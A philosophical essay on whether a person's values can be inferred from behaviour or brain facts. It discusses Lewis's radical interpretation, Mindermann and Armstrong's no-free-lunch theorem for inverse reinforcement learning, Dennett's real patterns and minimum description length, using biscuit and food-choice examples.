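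The principle of charity limits which beliefs and desires an interpreter can attribute to Karl. He should believe and desire what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and desire in his place. Lewis answers the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. His more careful version lets Karl disagree with us, but it requires a single method of learning from evidence that would lead to roughly our beliefs from our experience and roughly Karl's from his. It also requires a single set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. Karl's experience includes eating hundreds of biscuits, for example, so he presumably believes he is seeing a biscuit when one is in front of him. The word "roughly" allows for differences in training, and Lewis gives the example of whether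 Karl has learned to like raw eel.

Charity would not be enough without Rationalization either, because we would attribute to Karl an ordinary liking for biscuits even if he went out of his way to avoid bakeries.

Interpreters with different values might apply Charity and reach different accounts of Karl. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not a unique being. Facts about other people might help to correct for an eccentric interpreter, though those people would need interpreting too.

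Lewis also accepted that the constraints could leave more than one answer when no interpretation satisfies all of them and several compromises are equally good. He gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. He refused to believe that two interpretations could each satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ on what Karl wants. If somebody proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that others remained to be found. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, which begins with W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, the indeterminacy of interpretation means that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

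Lewis called his refusal a credo, which seems the right word, because no example could refute it. His concession about compromises probably matters more for a person's values. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug, so Rationalization favours attributing to him a strong desire for it, while Charity and his own protests favour attributing a desire to be free of it. People tend to most want to know someone's true values in cases like this one, where no interpretation fits perfectly.

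### Planners and rewards

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann came to a similar problem from artificial intelligence, where researchers hope that a machine could infer what people want by watching what they do. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about how rational the people are. They use three terms:

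- A policy, *π*, specifies what a person would do in every possible situation.
- A reward function, *R*, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants.
- A planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her rationality, bias and forgetfulness.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit a person when *p(R) = π*, meaning that the planner, applied to the reward function, produces exactly her policy *π*, which is what she would do in each situation. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, even for situations that never arise, so watching her would teach the observer nothing new.

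Suppose that a woman takes a biscuit when she could have had an apple. At least three pairs fit this choice.

| Interpretation | Reward for biscuit | Reward for apple | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational agent who likes biscuits | 1 | 0 | Take whatever has the highest reward |
| An anti-rational agent who dislikes biscuits | −1 | 0 | Take whatever has the lowest reward |
| An agent with no preferences and a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Take the biscuit, whatever the rewards are |

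The first interpretation seems sensible only because the example contains a single choice. To extend it to everything the woman does, Mindermann and Armstrong give a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. She then wants to trip whenever she trips, and wants to forget her keys whenever she forgets them. They call all three pairs degenerate when extended in this way. Most people would prefer a fourth interpretation, which also fits her behavior. In it, she values her health more than the biscuit but has a planner under which she gives in when she is tired.

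The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns the reward function into the policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy, which proves the theorem. So the woman's complete behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, a name mathematicians use for proofs that no method can succeed on every problem without assumptions.

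Although the apparent wants of Steiner's thermostat changed with its environment, observing a person in more environments wouldn't reveal her real wants here, because her policy already specifies what she would do in every environment. Observing her in enough environments would work if we knew she was rational, apart from some harmless ambiguity about the scale of the numbers that represent her wants.

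Nobody seriously thinks the woman is anti-rational, but opposite desires can explain the same action in ordinary life too. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with four tens. When she calls, she may want his money and think he is bluffing, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think he has the tens. The reward functions for these two desires are exact negatives of each other in that situation.

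Another appendix applies the formalism to people whose behaviour someone else has altered, by anything from manipulative advertising to drug injections. The retired teacher who gambles while taking a dopamine agonist fits this description. He may be rational throughout, with a reward function that includes gambling while he takes the tablets, or his reward function may never have changed and the tablets may have altered his planner. Both combinations of planner and reward function predict every bet he makes. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that someone overrides a person's preferences by putting him in a situation where he does badly by his own reward function, but applying this test requires knowing that function. Their definition also has no natural baseline, so merely failing to make him perfectly rational would count as overriding his preferences.

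A helper who is wrong about a person's reward function can make choices that are bad for her. Suppose he has to choose the woman's snack without knowing whether she values biscuits at 1 and apples at −1, or the reverse. If he guesses wrong, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If he tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 whichever snack she prefers. Using a result of Tom Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that a helper who can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

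They compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what the woman values is a fact about her and not about what ought to happen. It fits the planner better, since anyone who calls part of her behaviour a mistake applies a standard for how she ought to have reasoned.

Lewis's constraints explain why nobody takes the degenerate pairs seriously. Rationalization excludes only the anti-rational agent. The agent with no preferences satisfies it trivially, because all actions tie for the highest total when she desires nothing. The agent who wants whatever she does satisfies it perfectly, and better than any real person who sometimes gives in to temptation. Charity is needed to exclude these two, since hardly anyone thinks that in the woman's place they would want nothing, or would want to trip on the stairs.

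### The preference for simplicity

Infinitely many curves fit any set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. This preference for simpler explanations, known as Occam's razor, also overcomes many no-free-lunch theorems. Mindermann and Armstrong spend most of their paper arguing that it doesn't overcome theirs.

They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the simplest pair that fits the woman, and suppose its program is a million characters long. Another program can use it to obtain her policy, and needs only a few more lines to build any degenerate pair. For example, it can attach a reward function that is zero everywhere, or one that gives 1 to whatever the policy recommends. If these lines take 100 characters, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,100 characters. So the degenerate pairs are always among the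 simplest.

Simplicity also can't distinguish the woman's values from their opposites. For any planner and reward function that together fit her behaviour, we can negate the reward function and have the planner treat every reward as its negative. The two changes cancel, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer.

The remaining step is to show that the intended pair, the one that matches people's judgements about what she wants and where she goes wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong don't prove this. They call it a conjecture and offer three arguments:

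1. The intended pair has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, people who thought about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
2. It depends on judgements that vary from one person to another. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour differently, and people have changed their minds about which of two choices is rational after hearing an argument.
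3. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that turns behaviour into values.

The whole argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Someone could invent a language that abbreviated the intended pair to a single digit, and the conclusion would be false in that language.

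Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* finds in its appendices that the agent with no preferences still does well when a program's running time is added to its length, because her planner only has to follow the policy. Requiring only the reward function to be simple would favour the same agent, whose reward function is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture, such as an agent who acts out of habit in half of all situations and wants whatever she does in the rest.

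Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation can't supply them. People often agree about one another's preferences, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Lewis's principle of Charity would be one example.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Occam's razor may be sufficient after all. He pointed out that the degenerate pairs are simple only because one can build them from the simplest way of generating the person's behaviour. If that simplest way is the intended pair, then in the example above the intended pair would be the program of a million characters, and the degenerate pairs would all be slightly longer. An observer who chose the shortest program would therefore find the intended pair.

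The first part of the argument doesn't exclude this, and Kokotajlo thinks the three arguments for the conjecture don't either. Human behaviour is extremely complex, so the intended pair may be extremely complex and still be the simplest available. It contains more information than the behaviour alone, but so does every way of generating the behaviour. The long failure to find it proves little, because physicists are still searching for the laws of nature too.

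He also argues that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain the course of events, *E*, by applying laws, *L*, to initial conditions, *C*, so that *L(C) = E*. Degenerate pairs exist here too, such as one with no initial conditions and the single law that *E* happens. Most philosophers of science would not see this as a reason to give up on Occam's razor.

One reader answered that a degenerate pair does no harm in physics as long as physicists only want predictions. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. If the only law is that *E* happens, then posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. Another reader accepted that a mechanical search for the shortest program would probably fail to answer such questions in physics too. But this reader thought that if physicists can answer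 them, it is because physics really does work by simple laws, whereas it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

Armstrong answered with an analogy. Suppose one compressed file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. Unless the second picture is easy to derive from the first, the second file has to be bigger. The shared picture is the woman's behaviour, and the extra one is the full record of her biases, which only the intended pair contains. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needed to prove, that there is no simple way to derive the biases from the behaviour. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way, but thought the claim needed support and that everyone's failure so far to find one counted against it.

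Kokotajlo seems to be right that Mindermann and Armstrong have not shown that the intended pair is more complex than its rivals. But he does not challenge their original theorem, and he argues only that the simplest pair could be the intended one, which he suspects it isn't. He expects that the simplest account of what generates human behaviour would have many parts and would not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, so people would have to debate which parts a helper should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

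The minus signs are also a bigger problem for values than for physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Using the angel theory would make no practical difference. But two accounts of a person can predict the same behaviour and recommend opposite ways of helping her. One reader of the essay gave the example of a woman who drinks a lot of coffee. If she wants the coffee, a helper should bring her more, but if she drinks it only because she can't wake up otherwise, the helper should help her cut down. The reader added that one could equally infer that everyone wants heroin and avoids it by mistake.

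### Looking inside the brain

So far the observer has known only what the woman does. Lewis's investigator also knows what goes on inside Karl, and people who behave identically may have different brains. In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say it wouldn't without a further rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

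Armstrong answered in his next essay by distinguishing three kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer knows how the agent would respond to anything. With white-box access, she also knows the algorithm inside, including which components send signals to which others. With structured white-box access, the components also have labels that identify the beliefs, the preferences and the parts that select actions. A complete scan of the woman's brain would give only white-box access, because neurons don't have labels.

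He uses a diagram of an agent to show how little the wiring alone determines. In the diagram, observations feed into beliefs and preferences, and both feed into a component that selects actions. If somebody erases the labels, one can restore them with "beliefs" and "preferences" swapped, and the arrows will still make sense. One can also stretch the label "action selector" over nearly the whole agent, so that beliefs and preferences only pass signals along. This is the agent with a fixed habit again, and it is simpler to describe than the intended labelling because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between the components.

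Internal access does narrow the choice, however. An investigator could find out whether the woman's brain compares the biscuit with the apple or just runs a habit that ignores both, which would be a good reason to reject the third row of the table. The investigator would be assuming that preferences take part in comparisons. Armstrong suggests many similar assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. He hopes to accumulate enough of them that only something that is clearly a preference will fit. These assumptions look very much like Lewis's platitudes, although Armstrong arrived at them while trying to make a machine work.

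A reader also raised the possibility that no component of the brain corresponds to preferences. Preferences might instead be a function of everything in the brain, which observers calculate but the brain never does. If so, a search for the part of the woman that contains her values would fail even though she has them. This is roughly what one would expect if values exist at the psychological level, just as a company can be in debt without any part of its offices containing the debt.

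### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He holds that a person's preferences are an interpretation that somebody chooses for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's observer takes the intentional stance to make predictions, whereas Armstrong's wants to find out what would satisfy people. Armstrong thinks that the best interpretation for this purpose may differ from the one that predicts best.

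Armstrong attributes the strong impression that other people's preferences are simply there to what he calls an empathy machine, which evolution has given to nearly everyone. People interpret others by treating them as similar to themselves, and since their interpretations tend to agree, the results feel like facts. They used to interpret the weather in the same way. "Thor is angry" comes easily to a human being, although it is a far more complicated hypothesis than electromagnetism. Armstrong thinks that a superintelligent machine that predicted human behaviour perfectly might conclude that people are fully rational, and that this conclusion would not be wrong.

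A reader called Veedrac objected that he really does prefer a happy and meaningful life to a life of agony, and that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. He compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, as Anders Celsius's original scale did by putting boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, but nobody concludes from this that whether a kettle is hot is a matter of interpretation.

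This is a good reply to the argument from minus signs. If "reward" is only a number that a planner uses, then reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner may just be another way of writing down the same fact. If "reward" means something more, such as what the woman enjoys or endorses, then her enjoyment and endorsement are evidence against the reversed pair. Either way, there is little reason to think that she might secretly hate everything she pursues. But the comparison doesn't settle whether she values the biscuit or gave in to it. People who disagree about that aren't just describing the same fact on different scales, because they would give her different snacks.

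Armstrong's view also goes beyond what he and Mindermann proved. They showed that behaviour doesn't determine a reward function without further assumptions. This doesn't show that nothing determines it, just as Steiner's list of difficult choices didn't show that people have no true values. Armstrong told Veedrac it was enough for him that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can partly define through empathy and self-reflection. Someone who accepted the psychological accounts of valuing might instead regard empathy and self-reflection as ways of discovering what those preferences are.

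### How many assumptions an observer needs

Armstrong says that his theorem with Mindermann is relevant but doesn't justify general scepticism. In the optimistic one of two scenarios he describes, an observer needs only a few labelled examples of biases and preferences to get a rough idea of what a preference is. She can then learn the rest from novels and psychology papers, because she can now read them as testimony and not just as more behaviour.

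In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a taste, and that the moral concern for purity reuses some of the machinery of disgust. An observer who can't yet tell a preference from a bias may also be unable to use what people have written. Armstrong quotes Herodotus's remark that civil strife is as much worse than war as war is worse than peace. To decide how seriously to take it, the observer has to consider who Herodotus was and whether he was exaggerating, which already requires understanding human minds.

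Sammy Martin suggested in a comment that an observer could compare what people do with what they approve of. The woman takes the biscuit on Wednesday, although she would have approved of taking the apple. Her preferences are presumably the same when she acts and when she approves, so the difference should come from bias. Martin acknowledged that approval is also biased and that an observer would still need some labels. His method also assumes that a real preference shows up in both acting and approving. Someone who accepts the strength account of valuing would dispute that assumption.

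Machines trained on human writing now attribute wants and lapses to people much as people do, which somewhat supports the optimistic scenario. But they learned this from writers who already had the concepts of wants and lapses, so their success doesn't show that an observer could do without those concepts.

### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the man values not having a scorpion in his bedroom. He assumes that the cousin values his health, which a scorpion would threaten, and doesn't need to have seen how the cousin behaves towards scorpions.

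His formula for the value *V* of an outcome *o* is

*V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)*

Here *r(o)* is the value of the outcome for its own sake, and each impact is the difference the person thinks the outcome makes to something else she cares about. Suppose Miriam values catching flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0. She thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of catching it without a vaccination and a 5 per cent chance with one. The impact of the vaccination is then (−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = 15. If she values the sting of the needle at −2, being vaccinated is worth 13 to her. If she were already immune to flu, the impact would be 0 and being vaccinated would be worth −2.

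If an observer sees Miriam at the clinic and records only that vaccinations are rewarding to her, the observer has misunderstood her and won't be able to predict that she will also avoid a colleague with a cough. De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers often make this mistake because they represent people's values as a simple ranking. A ranking can show that Miriam values both the vaccination and her health, but not that she values one because of the other.

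This structure makes some of the degenerate pairs look much worse. An agent who wants whatever she does would have thousands of unrelated basic values, while Miriam's choices make sense together once one knows a few things about her. But assumptions are still needed. If every basic value in the formula changes sign, every derived value changes sign too, so that flu is worth 100 and the vaccination −13. An anti-rational Miriam who always chose what she valued least would still go to the clinic. De Font-Reaulx avoids this result by assuming that people are instrumentally rational, meaning that they mostly do what they believe will get them what they want. He thinks neuroscience overwhelmingly supports this view, but the dispute about whether the brain computes values suggests that the support is weaker.

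The method also requires someone to decide first that Miriam values health for its own sake and that her occasional cigarette is a lapse. An observer can then infer a great deal from her valuing health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help a man to smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes that it is harmless. The psychological accounts of valuing disagree about this case, and the formula works equally well with the man's actual beliefs or with corrected ones.

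### Fixing values and reading them off

Lewis thinks that the physical facts fix what a person values, but that someone who knew those facts could not work out the person's values without further assumptions. His investigator knows everything about Karl's body and still needs Charity and Rationalization. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem supports the view that values cannot be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong's examples of relabelled components extend this point to the brain, though less rigorously, because he has no theorem there. Neither the theorem nor the examples bear on whether the physical facts fix a person's values.

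Chess shows how both positions can be right. A complete physical description of two people and thirty-two pieces of wood might fix who is winning, but nobody could tell who that is from the description without knowing the rules. The rules add nothing physical to the game. Lewis could likewise say that the platitudes add nothing to Karl and only specify what it takes for something in him to count as a desire.

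Armstrong could answer that chess players agree about the rules, whereas people disagree about what is rational and which of their own choices were mistakes. That seems true, and it suggests that the physical facts might fix some of a person's values but not others. Nearly every version of the platitudes implies that the woman values her sister's good opinion. But the platitudes may not determine whether she values the biscuit more than Monday's resolution, and if they don't, complete knowledge of her body would not help the investigator.

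Knowing the physics of a whole community, including the people who make these assumptions, would not by itself let an investigator do without them. The platitudes are presumably somewhere in speakers' brains, but she would still have to recognise which brain states they were and what they meant. Armstrong considers a version of this idea and thinks that there may be no principled way to extract the human understanding of minds without already having it. Human investigators have it because they grew up among people who talk about what they want. A chemist from another planet who had never taken part in such talk might predict every bite the woman took and still have no reason to sort the bites into those that expressed her values and those that didn't.

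## Simplicity against accuracy in describing a person

To predict that the woman will reach for a biscuit, the chemist from another planet would have to track billions of molecules. A neighbour who knows that the woman is hungry and likes ginger could usually make the same prediction in a second, but would be wrong more often than the chemist. So perhaps the right level for describing a person's values is the one that best balances simplicity against accuracy. If this criterion worked, it could justify describing values in psychological terms without assuming what counts as rational.

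### Dennett's bars and dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks whether beliefs really exist and compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists find useful. The usefulness matters because anybody can define a useless point, such as Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that fits around all the socks he has ever lost. He thinks talk of beliefs and desires is more like talk of centres of gravity, because it picks out a real pattern in what people do.

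Dennett explains what makes a pattern real with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. A computer program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white along each row, so that five black bars appear. Random errors then change some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions is usually shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. When there are too many errors, the list of exceptions becomes as long as the dot-by-dot list, and no pattern remains.

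Naming the picture "F" and sending one letter would not generally save bits, because the sender and receiver would then need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots. There are so many of these pictures that the names would take up to 900 bits themselves.

An observer can also choose how much error to tolerate. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot by assuming simple bars and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a far more complicated pattern that fails only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he спends less time working out each bet than Brown does, and gets just as rich by betting more often. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for calling one of them right and the other wrong.

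His next example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on or off according to one simple rule. Applying the rule predicts every square perfectly. In principle, somebody could arrange the squares to form a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a good player would do. The second method is riskier, since the computer may play badly, but a person can do it in her head. It saves work even though the rules of chess are longer than Conway's rule. Simplicity can therefore mean a short description or an easy calculation, and a the shorter description may be harder to calculate with.

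### Two readings of Ella

Dennett then makes Jones and Brown interpreters of a woman called Ella. They agree about most, but not all, of what she believes and wants, and Brown predicts that she will kill herself while Jones doesn't. Dennett says the outcome may not show who understood her. If Ella does kill herself, Jones can count this among the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak. Dennett holds that if both do equally well in the long run, and neither can improve his interpretation by studying the other's successes, no deeper fact settles which beliefs and desires were really hers.

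The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of this kind to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, much as Veedrac did in answering Armstrong. Dennett thinks the comparison understates how much the interpretations differ, because converting between temperature scales doesn't change what anyone would bet, while Brown and Jones bet differently on whether Ella will live.

Dennett allows that an interpretation can be refuted. If Jones had to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates, he would have lost. But the two men tie only if a wrong guess about suicide counts the same as a wrong guess about steak, and hardly anyone who wanted to know what Ella valued would count them equally. Someone who gives the suicide more weight has a reason to prefer Brown, but that reason comes from a view about which facts matter most in a life, not from the tally of predictions.

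The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of one of Dennett's books, raises a mathematical objection. For signals of a suitable statistical kind, there is a technique for building the smallest model that predicts as well as anything based on the signal can. Such a model might break ties, though the review adds that nobody had yet proved it unique. It would help only an interpreter who wanted all the predictive power available, which neither Jones nor Brown does. The smallest such model of Ella also might not mention anything she wants.

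### Fractions for pi

Steiner has compared the search for true values to asking for the true rational approximation of pi. The number 3 is easy to remember and wrong by about 0.14. The fraction 22/7 is wrong by about 0.0013, and 355/113 is wrong by about 0.0000003 but is harder to remember. None of them is the true approximation, and which to use depends on the job. He thinks describing human values is similar, except that it involves an enormous number of trade-offs between simplicity and accuracy instead of one.

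But some fractions are much more accurate for their length than others. *The never-repeating digits of π can be approximated by 22/7 = 3.142857* shows that the five digits of 179/57 give only three correct digits of π. The six digits of 355/113 give seven, and no fraction with a numerator up to 10,000 comes closer. Psychology could likewise be unusually accurate for its length, which would help to explain why nearly everybody uses it.

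The comparison also doesn't specify what corresponds to pi. If pi stands for the woman's true values, those values exist and the models approximate them, as believers in true values already think. Steiner presumably means pi to stand for her behaviour, or the physics beneath it. In that case, "she values her health" approximates something that isn't a value, and a closer approximation wouldn't necessarily describe what she values any better.

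One reply to Steiner used the example of a robot whose goals were written by an engineer. Other people could model the robot as a circuit or as a program and attribute different goals to it at each level, but the engineer's phrase "the goals I wrote in" would still refer to one set of goals. Having several workable descriptions of a person therefore doesn't show that the phrase "her values" is ambiguous. But nobody wrote in the woman's goals, so something else has to determine what the phrase refers to.

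### An invented example: a thousand choices of food

Statisticians have a way of putting simplicity and accuracy on one scale. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that the best hypothesis *H* for some data *D* is the one that minimises

*L(H) + L(D | H)*

where *L(H)* is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and *L(D | H)* is the number needed to state the data with its help, which mostly means recording its mistakes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the same definition and notes that a complex model is penalised unless it shortens the description of the data. When Grünwald applies this to curves drawn through scattered points, the shortest total tends to belong to one that follows the trend without touching every point.

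In an invented example, an observer records a woman choosing between two foods 1,000 times. A psychological rule, that she picks the sweeter one unless she is thinking about her health, takes 50 bits to state and predicts 90 per cent of her choices correctly. A biochemical model of her glucose, hormones and neurons takes 100,000 bits and predicts 99 per cent correctly.

The observer still has to record where each of them goes wrong. If a model errs in a fraction *e* of choices, and its errors follow no further pattern, an efficient code needs on average

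*−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)*

bits for each choice. This comes to about 0.469 bits when *e* is 0.1 and 0.081 bits when *e* is 0.01. For 1,000 choices, the psychological rule therefore needs about 469 bits for its errors and the biochemical model about 81.

| Choices recorded | Bits to list every choice | Total for the psychological rule | Total for the biochemical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 519 | 100,081 |
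| 100,000 | 100,000 | 46,950 | 108,079 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 469,046 | 180,793 |

With 1,000 choices, the biochemical model is a hundred times as long as the plain list it was meant to shorten, so it fails Dennett's test for describing a real pattern in those data even though it is nearly always right. It saves about 0.388 bits per choice compared with the psychological rule, which offsets its extra 99,950 bits after roughly 257,000 choices. A woman who chose between foods ten times a day would take about seventy years to make that many.

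The best level of description therefore depends on how much the observer has to predict, but it would be very odd if her values depended on that too. Nothing happens to her when the record reaches its 257,000th entry, so it is hard to believe that she values sweetness and health until then and something biochemical afterwards. A defender of the method could answer that the record should cover everything she would do in any possible situation, as it does for Mindermann and Armstrong's observer. The best level would then no longer change as the record grew, but with so much to predict, the biochemical model would easily be the best.

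The observer can also improve the psychological rule by adding another psychological clause. Suppose that "and she gives in when she is tired" adds 20 bits to the rule and raises its accuracy to 93 per cent. The total for 1,000 choices falls from 519 bits to about 436, and the biochemical model's total doesn't fall below the rule's until about 350,000 choices. But the clause "and she wants sweetness more when she is tired" would add about as many bits and could serve equally well, so counting bits doesn't settle whether tiredness changes her reward or her planner.

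### Whether compression finds what is there

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that compression cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data can be written as any pattern plus a remainder, and scientists often find several useful patterns in one set. For example, the sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates, and some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies. It is also 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of factors such as tides, currents and wind. The first pattern is the simplest and leaves the most unexplained.

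McAllister's main argument against compression is that the noise affects which pattern compresses the data best. Suppose a real cause produces the pattern that best compresses the results of one experiment. By changing the other influences on the experiment, somebody could produce a second set of results that a bogus pattern compresses better, even though the real cause operates exactly as before.

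The same thing could happen to the woman. At home, her concern for her health may explain much of what she eats. In hospital, where nausea and a short menu largely determine her choices, the shortest rule might be that she takes whatever comes first on the trolley. An observer who relied on compression would have to drop the concern from the description during her stay and put it back when she went home, even though she might care about her health just as much throughout.

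McAllister concludes that every pattern in the data reflects some structure in the world. This seems too permissive to help much here. If every pattern in the woman's eating is real, then being real isn't enough to make a pattern one of her values, and we still have to choose among them on other grounds.

### The narrow zone of abstraction

Steiner claimed in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) that values appear only in a narrow zone, "more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics". Discussing how a machine might model values as people do, he argued that scoring it only on prediction and giving it plenty of resources would push it towards a lower level of abstraction, where its model would no longer contain anything that works like human values.

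The invented example behaves in much this way. Scored on errors alone, the biochemical model wins immediately. Charging for length delays this until about 257,000 choices, but doesn't prevent it. There is an upper edge as well. Suppose a still cruder rule, that people take whatever is nearest, costs 5 bits and is right 80 per cent of the time. It gives a shorter total than the psychological rule for anything up to about 180 choices. A machine that always used the shortest description would therefore begin with population statistics, spend a while on psychology, and end up with biochemistry. (Whether the zone is really narrow is another matter, since 180 to 257,000 is quite a wide range and other invented numbers would change it.)

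A commenter objected that his values did involve biology and population statistics, because he wanted his body to stay healthy and he wanted a large population of people living happy lives. Steiner answered that he was describing the language people use to express their values, not what they are allowed to care about. People who want to be healthy don't specify what each organ should do, let alone the parts of each cell. With present technology, "healthy" and an organ-level description might lead to the same decisions. With better technology, a person who wanted to be healthy might be content to become a cyborg, but a person who wanted her body to keep matching the lower-level description would refuse.

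This is a good answer to the objection, and it shows what can go wrong when a value is described at the wrong level. A machine that had recorded the woman's wish for health as a wish for two working natural kidneys would turn down an artificial kidney on her behalf. But some people do want to keep the organs they were born with, and say so. For them, the organ-level description would be right. The example therefore supports using the person's own concept to extend a want to new cases, and that concept is often abstract but needn't be.

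The commenter also thought that knowledge of the lower levels should help, provided the machine found a good way to express people's values in those terms. Steiner replied that a machine that divides the world into different categories than we do won't extend our values to new cases as we would. Both could be right, since a biochemical definition of health that allowed for artificial organs would work well, but whoever wrote it would first have to know that health can include them.

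The commenter objected that Steiner's argument would also imply that a visitor to a foreign country can't learn what people there value. Visitors can learn this, even though each human brain develops its own way of encoding concepts, as Nick Bostrom says in *Superintelligence*. Steiner accepted that people's values can diverge over unfamiliar cases, as on Alexander's rail map. He suspected that a visitor who predicts those cases too has learned which concepts the foreigners use. A visitor who saw only a little of their behaviour, and couldn't talk to them, would do much worse.

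The commenter suggested that in that case the machine should ask people. It could list every reasonable way of extending what it has learned, construct cases in which these give different answers, and question people until few candidates remain. Steiner doubted that people's answers would be reliable enough, because they contradict themselves about remote possibilities they have barely considered. His doubt seems excessive in the kidney case, since a patient can be told what the operation involves and take a month to decide. The doubt is more reasonable for the distant futures Steiner had in mind, where nobody has any experience to draw on.

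### Grue and the choice of words

Steiner also insisted that data never determine how to go beyond them, so this information has to come from somewhere else. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a closely related point. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen date, such as the first day of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

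An obvious objection is that "grue" is complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" complicated, because they would have to define it as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

The words for values can vary in the same way. A community might have a single word, "orgal", for having all one's original organs in good order, and no word for health. Its members could briefly describe the woman as wanting to be orgal, but to say what English speakers mean by "healthy", they would need a phrase like "orgal, or fitted with artificial parts that do the same work". Until artificial organs exist, both descriptions make the same mistakes about her, and which one is shorter depends only on the community's vocabulary.

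It also affects the numbers in the invented example. The psychological rule is 50 bits long only if the observer already has words such as "sweeter" and "health". An observer who started with the biochemist's vocabulary would have to define those words. If the definitions took 200,000 bits, the psychological rule would be both longer and less accurate than the biochemical model, and so a worse description however many choices the observer recorded.

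A theorem in computer science limits this kind of dependence. Grünwald explains that for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same data differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the data are. With enough data, the choice of language hardly matters. Grünwald warns that with small samples, however, the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the language. The psychological rule is preferred when the record contains relatively few choices, so its advantage may depend on such details. Once the record is long enough to make the length of a dictionary unimportant, the more accurate model will be preferred anyway.

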